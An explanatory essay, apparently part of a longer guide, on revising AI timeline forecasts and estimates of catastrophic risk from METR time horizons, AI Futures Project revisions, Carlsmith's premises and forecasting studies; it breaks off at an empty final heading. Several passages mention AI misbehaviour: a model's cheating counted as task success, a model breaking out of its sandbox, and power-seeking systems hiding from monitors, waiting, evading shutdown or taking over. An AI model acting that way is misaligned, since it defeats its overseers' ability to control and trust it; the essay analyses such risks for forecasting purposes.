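Some large changes in a score give no information about strategy. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) reports that METR's estimate for the model was 11.3 hours when cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours when it counted as success. The model's ability was the same in both cases. The table lists results that would be more informative and some that readers could easily misread.

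| Evidence | Gap closing | Gap stalling | Shows neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judgment tasks | METR's staff start using evaluations that AI designed, and several new models in a row get better grades | Grades stay near the bar for a year while horizons on checkable tasks keep doubling | A better grade after METR changes its graders or its bar |
| Employees' work | Models meet every rubric item on more of Epoch's tasks, including open-ended ones | Average scores rise but the work still needs correcting | A higher success rate because employees hand over easier jobs |
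| Simulated businesses | Even the worst runs stay solvent, against rivals that adapt | The best runs earn more but others still collapse | A higher average that comes from a loophole in the simulation |
| Games and unfamiliar worlds | New models do well on a new test as soon as it appears, with the standard setup | Models master each test after some months but start near zero on the next | A gain that appears only with a setup adapted to one model |
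| Long runs | Agents find and repair their own mistakes when no program flags them | Agents make fewer slips but still build on the ones they miss | A longer horizon that depends on counting cheating as success |

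## Revising a timeline forecast when planning improves or stalls

A timeline forecast is a probability distribution over the date at which AI reaches a stated level of ability. When AI planning improves or stalls, a forecaster has to decide how far to shift that distribution. Some forecasters count the breakthroughs still missing and guess how long each will take. Others extrapolate a measurement that has been rising steadily. The same news about planning can change these two kinds of forecast by very different amounts.

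### Counting missing breakthroughs

In 2019, Russell listed four missing breakthroughs, including the discovery of high-level actions. He put no dates on them, but if they arrive one after another and each takes ten years on average, the expected wait would be 40 years. Achieving one would cut it to 30.

If researchers work on all four at once, the saving is much smaller. If each breakthrough has the same constant chance of arriving every year, again with an average wait of ten years, the expected wait for the last of the four is 10 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4), or about 21 years. With three left, it is about 18 years. Achieving one breakthrough therefore saves only two and a half years, because the total wait depends on whichever comes last.

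Both calculations treat the breakthroughs as unrelated. But language model agents learned to plan without anyone inventing a method for discovering actions, and the training that taught them to plan also improved their other abilities. If more of the same training is likely to close the remaining gaps, the estimated wait should fall by much more than ten years.

Suppose a forecaster considers two views. On the invention view, somebody has to invent each missing piece, which takes ten years. On the scaling view, bigger models and more training will supply the pieces at a rate of one every two years. The forecaster starts out giving the scaling view a 10 percent chance, so the expected wait is

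0.9 × 40 + 0.1 × 8 = 36.8 years.

Then planning arrives through scaling. The forecaster thinks this was nine times as likely on the scaling view as on the invention view. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds on the scaling view by nine, which takes them from 1 to 9 to even. Three breakthroughs remain, so the expected wait is now

0.5 × 30 + 0.5 × 6 = 18 years.

The average wait has fallen by almost 19 years, much of it because of what the forecaster learned about how breakthroughs happen. That average combines two very different views, one implying about six more years and the other about thirty. If each piece has a constant yearly chance of arriving, the median wait is only about 11 years.

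The revised forecast depends heavily on the factor of nine. A sceptic could call the planning gap half closed, because agents plan mostly with actions that people have already named, and discovering new ones is still an open problem. With a factor of three, the probability of the scaling view rises only to 25 percent, and the expected wait is 24 years.

### Extending a trend

To extend the trend in task time horizons, a forecaster needs a starting point, a target and a doubling time:

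months to wait = doubling time × log₂(target ÷ current horizon).

The leading models have a 50 percent horizon of about 40 hours. A working year is about 2,000 hours, which is fifty times as long, or 5.6 doublings. If the horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months, as it has recently, it will reach a working year in about 20 months, in the summer of 2028. At the long-run rate of one doubling every seven months, it will take about 40 months, until early 2030.

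A working year is a natural target, but no law of nature makes it the right one.

| Target | Hours of work | Doublings from 40 hours | Wait at 3.6 months each | Wait at 7 months each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One month | 160 | 2.0 | 7 months | 14 months |
| One year | 2,000 | 5.6 | 20 months | 40 months |
| Three years | 6,000 | 7.2 | 26 months | 51 months |
| Ten years | 20,000 | 9.0 | 32 months | 63 months |
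| A hundred years | 200,000 | 12.3 | 44 months | 86 months |

Making the target ten times longer adds a year at the faster rate and almost two at the slower one. Requiring 80 percent success instead of 50 percent adds another 2.3 doublings, or about eight months at the faster rate, if the 80 percent horizon is a fifth of the 50 percent horizon. Errors in the starting point move the date less. Even the factor of 2.3 that ErnestScribbler allowed for errors in the human task times would move it by only about four months.

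The choice of tasks can matter more than any of this. The implied horizons are far shorter on the jobs that OpenAI's employees give their coding agents. At their recent rates of growth, the 50 percent horizon would reach a working year in late 2030, and the 80 percent horizon would take about 25 years to get there. Those horizons are too rough to support a forecast, but two people could use measurements from the same autumn and arrive in good faith at 2028 and the 2050s.

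### Cotra's forecast and its correction

In January 2026 Cotra forecast the longest 50 percent horizon that METR would report by the end of the year. Her median was 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of about 40. The record then was about five hours. Extending the long-run trend gave a little under 20 hours by December, and Cotra set her median higher because growth might have sped up.

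Cotra withdrew the forecast in early March. Claude Opus 4.6 had come out two and a half months after the previous record-holder, with a horizon of about 12 hours. She did not take that figure literally, but pointed out that Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of the 19 software tasks longer than eight hours in at least some attempts. Agents elsewhere had also written a web browser and a C compiler, projects that would take a person weeks or months. Her new guess for December was more than 100 hours, at least four times the old one.

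She barely changed her estimate for a larger milestone, the full automation of AI research by AI. In January she had given this a 10 percent chance of happening by the end of 2026. Other forecasters told her this seemed high, but the spring's evidence persuaded her that it was about right. Full automation needs research judgment and creativity as well as software engineering, and the new results were mostly about software.

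By November the leading models could finish tasks about a working week long. That is at the upper end of Cotra's January range and well below her March guess. METR had changed its tasks in the meantime, so the comparison is rough, but Cotra seems to have been right to raise her forecast, though perhaps by too much.

Cotra also gave a reason to set the target well below a year. Several people can't usefully split an hour of debugging, because each action depends on the one before, but they can split a month of building an online shop fairly well, since one person can write the checkout while another handles the inventory. Most projects that take years may be bundles of tasks that take a few weeks. If so, agents that could consistently do 80-hour tasks might manage projects of any size, with some dividing up the work and others carrying it out.

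On that argument, the decisive target is one doubling away at 50 percent success. But "consistently" implies a higher success rate. Starting from an 80 percent horizon of eight hours, the target is 3.3 doublings away, or about a year at the recent rate. Cotra doubts that the idea will work completely, because dividing a six-month project cleanly enough that workers can do their parts without seeing the whole might itself be a two-month task.

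### The AI Futures Project's revisions up to April

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) described month by month how AI might automate AI research and become superintelligent during 2027. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, has since published its revisions and the reasons for them.

In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo compared their AI 2027 scenario's predictions for 2025 with what had happened. They reported in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) that the measurable quantities had moved at about 65 percent of the predicted pace. The scenario, published in April 2025, put full automation of coding 21 months later, at the start of 2027. At 65 percent of the pace, it would take 32 months, so coding would be automated around the end of 2027 and superintelligence would follow in mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo also expected growth in computing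 power and staff to slow, which moved the period from automated coding to superintelligence to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

Individual results varied widely around the average. OpenAI's revenue had grown slightly faster than predicted. The best score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, was 74.5 percent in mid-2025, while the scenario's figure was 85 percent. With more data, the group later raised its estimate of the overall pace to about 75 percent.

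The AI Futures Project's usual milestone is the Automated Coder, an AI good enough that a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. In April, the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median for it from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Eli Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. METR's revised task collection had shown time horizons growing faster, and new models had kept up with that pace. Kokotajlo therefore cut his estimate of the horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Impressed by Opus 4.6, Kokotajlo also lowered the horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need, at 80 percent success, from three years to one.

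In a plain extrapolation, Kokotajlo's shorter doubling time moves the forecast more than his lower target does. Opus 4.6 had an 80 percent horizon of roughly an hour. Reaching three working years from there takes 12.6 doublings, or 69 months at the old rate. The lower target shortens this by about 9 months, and the shorter doubling time cuts another 16. The project's own model allows growth to accelerate, so its dates started earlier than these and moved less.

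### Why the project came to rely less on time horizons

By August the group wanted a better measure than time horizon. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) gave two reasons in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. The first is that nobody knows what time horizon an Automated Coder would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. The second is that people disagree strongly about how much the trend will accelerate.

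That disagreement matters more for distant targets. Suppose the next doubling takes 3.6 months. If each later doubling takes 10 percent less time than the one before, the horizon reaches a working year in about 16 months and a hundred working years in about 26, and it becomes infinite at 36 months. If each takes 10 percent more time instead, the horizon reaches a working year in about 26 months and a hundred working years in about 80. The two cases would be almost impossible to distinguish with the measurements made so far.

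The group's favourite replacement is coding uplift, which is how many times faster engineers at AI companies work because of AI. An uplift of 1 means AI makes no difference, so the forecast extrapolates uplift minus 1. Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2 in August 2026, a doubling time of five months for uplift minus 1, and an uplift of 20 for an Automated Coder. Uplift minus 1 then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028.

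The target matters less for uplift than for the quantity the group used before, which was hard to set a target for. Using 32, the value in the group's full model, instead of 20 would delay the date by only three or four months. The starting value is the larger problem because uplift is hard to measure. A METR study found an uplift between 1.04 and 1.2, which METR thought too low because people who expected AI to help were less likely to take part. Anthropic's employees put theirs at 4 on average, but they may be inclined to overestimate it. The same calculation gives the spring of 2029 with a starting value of 1.2 and the autumn of 2027 with a starting value of 4.

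A forecast based on AI companies' revenue gave a similar date to the other two methods, which the group found somewhat encouraging. The agreement is weaker support than it looks, because all three methods extrapolate from the recent growth of much the same models, so a slowdown could make them all wrong.

The August medians for an Automated Coder were November 2027 for Kokotajlo, January 2029 for Brendan Halstead and January 2030 for Lifland. Kokotajlo and Lifland had each moved their median about half a year earlier since April. They disagreed much more about how late the milestone might come. Kokotajlo gave a 10 percent chance that it would come after April 2030, while Lifland gave a 10 percent chance that it would come after October 2070.

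### The November revision

The evidence that moved the group most in 2026 came from a study inside Anthropic rather than from a time horizon. From August to October, METR staff worked at the company to find out how much AI was speeding up its research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data. They concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025. They guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration.

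The main measurement was Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. The index had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before. If AI supplies 80 percent of the extra 0.9, AI alone multiplies the pace of progress by about 1.7. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) reached the same figure in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. Three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of their model had given less than a 4 percent chance of an effect this large by November.

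They responded by changing their forecast for a different milestone, the Superhuman AI Researcher. This is roughly the point at which a company would do better with AI researchers alone than with the world's best human researchers and no AI. In August Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, had given it a 50 percent chance of arriving before 2029. In November all the authors thought it would probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slowed down.

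Their simple extrapolations gave dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028. When they kept only the runs of their full model that matched the 1.7 figure, the median was February 2027. Adding the requirement that AI had sped up progress by only 1.2 times in May made the dates later.

This method takes METR's estimate more or less at face value, but METR would not be surprised if the true acceleration were 1.3 or 3. When METR included models from all developers, the rate was only 1.4 times the earlier one. With the same 80 percent share, AI would then be multiplying progress by about 1.3, which is much less surprising. Outsiders can't easily tell which figure is better. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. A reader who has seen only the public part has good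 reason to bring the date forward, but by less than the group did.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agreed with the direction and put the chance of such a researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 percent. Mowshowitz worried that some people were overreacting after having ignored months of similar statements from Anthropic and OpenAI before METR confirmed them. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* made a more modest revision, raising the chance of full automation of AI research by the end of 2028 from around 15 percent to a little below 30.

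### The case for expecting a stall

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, has long argued that predicting text is the wrong foundation for planning. *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022) proposes that machines learn a world model, which predicts the consequences of possible actions in abstract terms, and plan by searching those predictions at several time scales, much as a traveller thinks about flights before taxis. He has also argued that small errors accumulate as a language model writes, so that long outputs drift from correct ones.

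Recent results are hard to reconcile with the strong form of this view. Language models now finish week-long software projects, partly by finding and repairing their own errors, and they have learned the rules of unfamiliar game worlds by acting in them. These results don't rule out a narrower form of the view, which concerns areas like business and politics, where an action may have no visible effect for months and text may be a poor guide to what the effect will be. If such cases require a new kind of model, forecasts for them should use the breakthrough count rather than the trend line.

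Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of language models, objects to the trend line itself. In *The latest AI scaling graph*, Marcus and Davis (2025) argued that the time a task takes people depends on too many things to measure its difficulty. They thought one could assemble two reasonable sets of word-counting and question-answering tasks, one taking people 30 seconds on average and the other 20 minutes, such that GPT-4 would score 50 percent on both. They concluded that using the graph to predict future abilities was misguided.

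METR's graph has predicted progress fairly well on the kind of task METR measures. Growth continued for the next year and a half, faster than the original trend. Marcus and Davis had a stronger argument when they warned that software might differ from other work. They added that developers can easily produce extra training data for software, but not for many other fields.

METR's newer tests found models weak at open-ended work. Newsroom America reports that this did not surprise Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist and incoming professor at Berkeley, who welcomed the tests and said a fuller understanding would take much more work. That is a reason for wide error bars on any date that depends on judgment, but it is not enough to predict a stall.

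Naam argues that the forecasts are already failing. Extrapolating from benchmarks put the 80 percent horizon of the best models on 1 September at 26.7 hours, which is 133 times Naam's central estimate for work inside OpenAI. If the gap stayed at that size, real work would lag the trend by seven doublings, or about two years at 3.6 months per doubling. Naam thinks the gap is growing, in which case the lag would grow too.

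Developers could also run short of inputs. Once reinforcement learning takes up a large share of their computing budgets, they can expand it much further only by multiplying the whole budget, which costs far more.

### What would count as a stall

A forecaster should define a stall before one seems to be happening. The table starts from a 40-hour horizon and compares continued fast growth, a return to the long-run rate, and a complete stop.

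| Time from now | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 7 months | No growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 127 hours | 72 hours | 40 hours |
| 12 months | 403 hours | 131 hours | 40 hours |
| 18 months | 1,280 hours | 238 hours | 40 hours |

After six months, the horizons under fast and slow growth differ by less than a factor of two, and a new set of tasks can change a horizon by that much. After a year they differ by a factor of three, so a slowdown takes about a year to recognise. A complete stop should be fairly clear after six to nine months.

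People have misread shorter pauses before. Greenblatt had seen reasonable arguments that the horizon might reach eight hours by August 2025, but METR first estimated a little over two hours for GPT-5, released that month. From GPT-5 to Claude Opus 4.5 in November, the horizon grew slowly, at a rate that would double it in about six months. Two and a half months later, Opus 4.6 more than doubled the record.

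Even a long plateau in test scores shows that planning has stalled only if the test includes tasks that models still fail, since otherwise scores will level off however good the models get. The plateau should appear across several developers, because one company's disappointing release may only mean that its training run went badly. Forecasters also need to know whether developers are holding back stronger models.

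How far to move the date depends on the kind of stall. If growth returns to a doubling every seven months, the date for a working-year horizon moves from the summer of 2028 to early 2030. A complete stop for a year is harder to interpret. A forecaster who delays the date by only that year is assuming that growth will then resume at the old rate. If progress instead requires a new breakthrough, and breakthroughs take ten years, the date slips by eleven years. With even chances of each, the expected delay is six years.

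Progress could also stall on judgment but continue on tasks that a program can check. That should delay the expected date at which AI could direct research or run a company, and barely change the date for automated coding. For example, one Redwood Research author expects that by the end of 2026 AI will have a 50 percent horizon of years to decades on software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas. The author still thinks full automation of AI research by the end of 2028 is unlikely.

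### Common errors

- **Taking the most likely year for the median.** When Kokotajlo and colleagues published *AI 2027*, 2027 was the single year they thought most likely, and their medians were somewhat later. A forecast with a long tail of late dates can easily have its peak years before its midpoint.
- **Comparing different milestones.** Automating coding, automating research and outdoing experts at everything could be years apart. Kokotajlo's August median for an Automated Coder and the group's November forecast for a Superhuman AI Researcher both fall in 2027, but the second is a much bolder claim.
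- **Moving the date for expected progress.** If a forecast already assumes a doubling every 3.6 months, a new record on that line should leave the date alone. Only a model well above or below the line is news.
- **Counting one improvement twice.** The models that closed part of the planning gap also made the trend steeper. Someone who crosses planning off a list and then shortens the doubling time as well has used the same evidence two times.
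- **Treating equal multiples as equal steps.** The uneven steps that Nguyen and Fithian found among shorter tasks are a warning that the doublings between a week and a year may not be equally hard either.
- **Forgetting the conditions.** The AI Futures Project's August dates assume that developers go as fast as they technically can. If companies or governments slow development on purpose, the milestones will come later, and the delay will be no evidence that planning is hard.
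- **Preparing for a single date.** Small changes in a growth rate move the result a lot, so Mowshowitz advises against any plan that fails if superintelligence arrives in 2027, and equally against one that fails if it doesn't.

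## Revising an estimate of catastrophic risk

A forecaster who becomes certain that highly capable planning systems will exist by 2030 still has to judge whether people will use dangerous ones and whether those systems could take power and keep it. In 2021, Joe Carlsmith gave each of his six premises a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones were true, which shows how much each judgement matters.

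### What each premise contributes

| What has to be true by 2070 | Carlsmith's probability | Overall risk if this were certain |
|---|---|---|
| Feasibility: people can afford to build capable AI systems that plan and understand power | 65% | 7.9% |
| Incentives: people have strong reasons to build and use them | 80% | 6.4% |
| Difficulty: safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that look attractive | 40% | 12.8% |
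| Harm: some systems seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 7.9% |
| Disempowerment: almost all of humanity permanently loses power | 40% | 12.8% |
| Catastrophe: that loss destroys most of what the future could have held | 95% | 5.4% |

The six probabilities multiply to 5.1 percent, which Carlsmith rounds to 5. Progress in long-horizon planning most directly affects the feasibility estimate. A reader who started from Carlsmith's 65 percent for feasibility and is now certain that such systems are coming should raise the overall risk from 5.1 to 7.9 percent. If planning hit a lasting obstacle and the reader cut the feasibility estimate to 30 percent, the overall risk would fall to 2.4 percent.

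The 7.9 percent is the conditional risk, the probability of catastrophe given that AI has reached the stated level of ability. Evidence about feasibility can bring the overall estimate closer to that figure but can't change the figure. A larger increase has to come from the later premises, and the probabilities for difficulty and disempowerment can rise the most.

Carlsmith later raised his estimate to more than 10 percent, but he gave no new figures for the individual premises in the report. Greater confidence in feasibility can't explain all of the increase. If feasibility were certain and the other premises kept their original probabilities, the estimate would be 7.9 percent. He would add only a point or two for power-seeking scenarios that don't fit the premises, so the total would still be below 10 percent.

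None of these numbers is precise. When Carlsmith tried low and high values for the premises, the product ranged from about 1 to 40 percent. His central estimate also moved between 1 and 10 percent with his mood. The arithmetic is more useful for showing which judgements matter than for distinguishing a 5 percent risk from a 6 percent one.

### How planning evidence reaches the later premises

Faster progress leaves less time to prepare. Carlsmith put the probability that alignment is difficult at only 40 percent, partly because fifty years is a long time to learn how to control an AI's objectives. Forecasters who expect AI to take over AI research in 2027 can't count on having that long. Lifland and colleagues, who are among them, argue that companies are not on track to make such a system safe, and they call for a pause in development.

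How quickly AI abilities grow also affects the risk of disempowerment. Carlsmith thought people might well contain a series of worsening failures, such as AI systems stealing money or seizing infrastructure. Each failure could lead to product recalls, new laws or international agreements, much as nuclear accidents led some countries to use less nuclear power. If abilities grow very quickly, people have less time between the first alarming failure and one they can't reverse.

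Systems that arrive within two years will probably resemble today's, so today's agents are better evidence about them than about systems fifty years away.

Useful planners also support the premise that there will be strong incentives to build them. Carlsmith put a 20 percent chance on this premise being false, mainly because firms might do complex work with specialised programs that don't add up to a planner. That becomes less likely as more firms pay for agents that run for days, but removing the doubt only raises the total risk estimate from 5.1 to 6.4 percent. The same commercial pressure could affect the estimate more by making harm more likely. Carlsmith expected the less responsible developers to use risky systems anyway, and others to follow to avoid falling behind.

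Better planning would also make a misaligned system, one with objectives its designers did not intend, more dangerous. Carlsmith doubted that such systems would cause harm partly because they might have limited abilities or only short-term objectives. An agent that can pursue a plan for weeks and recover from setbacks is less limited in ability. Defenders would have better planners too, so the risk of disempowerment would rise less than the misaligned system's added ability alone would suggest.

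The behaviour of agents on long tasks is the most direct evidence, and it could raise or lower the estimate. Carlsmith found it plausible that training hard against visible power-seeking would help a lot. Years of agents finishing month-long jobs without taking access they weren't given would support this, while OpenAI's model that broke out of its sandbox counts against it. Thorstad argues that some kinds of misalignment should become rarer as systems improve. In one experiment, an agent trained to open chests with keys kept collecting keys and ignored the chests when keys were plentiful. Thorstad thinks a system trained on nearly all areas of human knowledge is much less likely to make that mistake.

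Two readers could therefore agree about planning ability and still reach very different estimates of overall risk. Suppose both put feasibility and incentives at 95 percent. One is worried by the short time left and chooses 50, 75 and 50 percent for difficulty, harm and disempowerment, which gives an overall risk of 16 percent. The other is reassured by how agents have behaved and chooses 25, 55 and 30 percent, which gives 3.5 percent.

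### Updating on a year of good behaviour

Suppose for a year many capable agents carry out month-long tasks under close monitoring, and none seeks power in unintended ways. A reader who takes feasibility as certain starts the year with an overall risk estimate of 7.9 percent. Difficulty and harm together give a 26 percent chance (0.40 × 0.65) that some of the systems people use will do enormous damage by seeking power. The absence of unintended power-seeking during the year is evidence about that 26 percent.

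The reader needs two likelihoods:

- If the systems are not dangerous, a quiet year has a 90 percent chance. The other 10 percent allows for false alarms.
- If some are dangerous and act openly, a quiet year has a 30 percent chance.

A quiet year is then three times as likely if the systems are safe as if they are dangerous. By Bayes' rule, observing one divides the odds of danger by three, from 26:74 to about 8.7:74, which lowers the probability of danger from 26 to 10.5 percent. The overall risk falls from 7.9 to 3.2 percent.

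That is a big improvement, but it depends on dangerous systems acting openly. A system that recognised the monitoring might hide its actions. Another might have nothing to hide yet, because seeking power was not worth the risk. Carlsmith points out that a system with long-term goals could behave well until long after its release, then change course if, for example, other AI systems had thrown society into disorder.

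In his later series, Carlsmith distinguishes between shaping what an AI wants and limiting what it can do. A year without incidents shows that the two together are working, but not how well the first would work alone. That record becomes less reassuring if developers then give the agents more access and less supervision.

Let w be the probability that dangerous systems, if there are any, would hide or wait. Systems that do so look as harmless as safe ones, so the chance of a quiet year given danger becomes

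0.9w + 0.3(1 − w).

| Chance that dangerous systems would hide or wait (w) | Probability of danger after a quiet year | Overall risk after a quiet year | Overall risk after an apparent incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 3.2% | 21.6% |
| 50% | 19% | 5.8% | 17.8% |
| 80% | 23% | 7.1% | 13.3% |
| 100% | 26% | 7.9% | 7.9% |

At 50 percent, the quiet year lowers the estimated risk by about a quarter instead of three-fifths, and at 100 percent it doesn't change the estimate. The last column gives the estimated risk if monitors report at least one case of power-seeking during the year, whether the report is correct or a false alarm.

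The revised estimates, weighted by the probability of each result, must average out to the original estimate. At 50 percent, the reader should expect a year without an incident with a probability of 82 percent, which would lower the estimate to 5.8 percent, and an incident with a probability of 18 percent, which would raise it to 17.8 percent. The weighted average is the original 7.9 percent. Anyone who would be alarmed by an incident should therefore be at least slightly reassured when none occurs.

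An incident may also change what people do. If it led to stricter laws and better security, and these cut the chance of disempowerment from 40 to 25 percent, the estimate would be 11.1 percent rather than the 17.8 percent that the behaviour alone would imply. It would still be higher than before the incident.

### Why a stall changes the near-term risk most

If progress in AI planning stalls, the systems in Carlsmith's argument will probably be delayed, but they may still arrive. This example assumes that the conditional risk stays at 7.9 percent and that any catastrophe would happen soon after the systems arrive.

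| | Before the stall | After the stall |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that such systems exist by 2040 | 90% | 50% |
| Risk of catastrophe by 2040 | 7.1% | 4.0% |
| Chance that they ever exist | 98% | 95% |
| Risk of catastrophe at any time | 7.7% | 7.5% |

The stall almost halves the risk of catastrophe by 2040 but hardly changes the risk over all time. Carlsmith's 5 percent estimate likewise covers only the period up to 2070, and he notes that a later date would raise it.

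A delay reduces the long-run risk only if people use the time to make AI safer. If better safety research and laws cut the conditional risk by a quarter, the long-run risk would fall to 5.6 percent. If developers instead spent those years improving AI's other abilities, so that long-horizon planning was the last to develop, the conditional risk might rise.

### The floor from other routes

Carlsmith's product leaves out some routes to catastrophe altogether. His extra point or two covers other kinds of AI power-seeking, but not people using AI to seize power, or a gradual loss of human influence through competition. If a reader treats these routes as independent of an AI takeover, the total is

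1 − (1 − takeover risk) × (1 − risk from other routes).

Suppose the other routes to catastrophe carry a 2 percent risk. With a takeover risk of 7.9 percent, the total is 9.7 percent. If a planning stall cuts the takeover risk to 2.4 percent, the total falls to 4.3 percent. Even if nobody ever built a long-term planner, the total would still be 2 percent. The stall therefore removes 56 percent of the total risk, not the 70 percent a reader would calculate by ignoring the other routes.

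The lower bound of the estimate can change too, because a stall in AI's long-horizon planning would probably slow gradual disempowerment. It would do much less to stop a dictator who did the planning himself.

### What forecasters said would change their minds

The likelihoods in the Bayesian example are invented. The Forecasting Research Institute has asked people with opposing views about AI for their own likelihoods. In 2022 it ran a tournament for specialists and for superforecasters, who have exceptional records at predicting world events. The two groups spent four months explaining their estimates of existential risk to each other, but neither materially changed the other's views, according to *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025).

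In the spring of 2023, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues ran a smaller study to find the reasons for the disagreement, published as *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024). They recruited 11 specialists who were concerned about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of whom were superforecasters. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. Participants estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or an almost permanent collapse of civilisation by 2100. The concerned group's median fell from 25 to 20 percent, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10 to 0.12 percent. Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding was probably not the main reason they disagreed.

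The participants also proposed events that could happen by 2030 and estimated what the risk would be if each one happened. From their answers, the researchers calculated the implied risk if it didn't happen. The table gives group medians, with the concerned group's figure first in each cell.

| Event by 2030 | Chance of the event | Risk if it happens | Risk if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, gather resources and evade shutdown | 25%; 1% | 25%; 1.0% | 22.8%; 0.10% |
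| Developers try to disable an expensive AI after it seeks power | 30%; 5% | 30%; 0.20% | 17.8%; 0.12% |
| Three of five named safety researchers halve their estimates of the risk | 20%; 3% | 6%; 0.10% | 32.4%; 0.10% |
| Superforecasters think a technology able to cause extinction is very likely by 2100 | 40%; 20% | 25%; 0.75% | 25%; 0.19% |
| AI solves new mathematical problems | 10%; 20% | 20%; 0.12% | 23.8%; 0.10% |

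Evidence of ability alone should change these estimates very little. Rosenberg and colleagues scored each question by how much its answer should change a forecast, compared with learning for certain whether the catastrophe would happen. For the median concerned participant, the mathematics question scored 0.29 percent of the maximum and a question about AI coding scored 0.48 percent, while both scored zero for the median sceptic. AI has since disproved the unit distance conjecture, but by the forecasters' own account in 2023, success at mathematics should barely change their estimates of the risk.

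The question about copying, resources and shutdown was expected to narrow the gap between the two groups more than any other, but only from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5 for a typical pair. A positive finding would raise the median sceptic's estimate of the risk tenfold, but sceptics gave it only a 1 percent chance. Most of the expected narrowing comes from the possibility that evaluators find nothing, in which case the concerned group would lower its estimates slightly. Some concerned participants would also have been reassured by a positive finding, because it would show that the evaluations worked.

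The shutdown question is closest to the Bayesian example. If developers had to disable a power-seeking AI, both groups' estimates would be about 1.7 times as high as if they didn't. The groups seem to agree fairly well about how strong this evidence is, but one starts with an estimate more than a hundred times the other's.

In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) looked for more informative forecasting questions by interviewing 21 experts and three superforecasters and turning their answers into 75 questions. Eight superforecasters and 11 experts then rated a selection. On average, the superforecasters put the chance of AI-related extinction by 2100 at 0.25 percent, and the experts put it at 16.8 percent. For each event, the table shows each group's average estimate of how many times higher the risk would be if the event happened.

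| Event | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| By 2030, AI systems block many people from their money, voting, travel or the internet | 13.4 times | 1.9 times |
| By 2030, experts find that a leading AI behaved deceptively in a costly incident | 3.2 times | 1.1 times |
| By 2050, developers try to disable an expensive AI after it seeks power | 2.4 times | 1.4 times |
| By 2040, machines match human intelligence | 1.0 times | 1.4 times |

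Superforecasters responded most to actual harm. They would multiply their estimate of the risk by 23 if AI unintentionally caused more than a million deaths by 2050 and the response was ineffective. For experts, the most informative question was whether anyone would have built a demonstrably safe human-level AI by 2070.

McCaslin and colleagues found that their questions for 2030 were on average nine times as informative as popular AI questions on forecasting websites. The multipliers are rough because only four to six experts answered each question, and one strong opinion helped put the question about blocked money and voting at the top.

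### Why the sceptics' estimates are so low

The sceptics in the 2023 study expected powerful AI. Their median estimate was a 90 percent chance that AI would outperform people in more than 95 percent of economically relevant fields by 2100, slightly above the concerned group's 88 percent.

They thought extinction would take many further steps, any of which could fail. Killing everyone is hard because people live in many places and conditions, and a disaster that killed most of humanity could leave survivors able to rebuild. They saw no convincing reason why AI would want to kill large numbers of people, expected society to respond to early warnings, and gave little weight to long theoretical arguments without real examples. Some expected that many less common tasks would still need humans.

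A sceptic who accepts the 90 percent can reach 0.12 percent by giving four further steps a probability of about 19 percent each. None of those figures looks extreme on its own, but the steps may not be independent. If AI had already escaped control and killed millions of people, the remaining steps would be much more likely than they seem today. Carlsmith warns that people find it hard to imagine the earlier steps having happened, and that adding premises tends to lower an estimate.

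Carlsmith also gives two reasons to suspect that his estimate is too high. His argument describes one very specific way the future could go, and such visions are usually wrong. Most of the people he discusses it with are friends and colleagues who were already worried.

The sceptics' 0.12 percent also covers fewer outcomes than Carlsmith's figure. Carlsmith would count it as a catastrophe if people survived but permanently lost power to AI, while the 2023 study would count this only if civilisation also collapsed. When Rosenberg and colleagues asked about a wider set of outcomes over the next thousand years, including a halving of the population and very low well-being, the medians were 30 percent for the sceptics and 40 percent for the concerned group. Much of the disagreement was therefore about timing. The sceptics' median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future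 was 2450, compared with 2045 for the concerned group.

Recent progress weakens the sceptics' case on timing. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with actual progress over the previous 18 months and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated it the most, while AI experts were closer. This is a reason to trust superforecasters less about dates, but it is much weaker evidence on whether an AI could kill everyone or whether governments would respond to warnings. Better performance on software projects doesn't settle either question.

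Many of the sceptics regarded even their own low estimates as worryingly high, and one saw no reason for governments to treat a 1 percent chance of most people dying differently from a 25 percent chance.

### The newer expert panel

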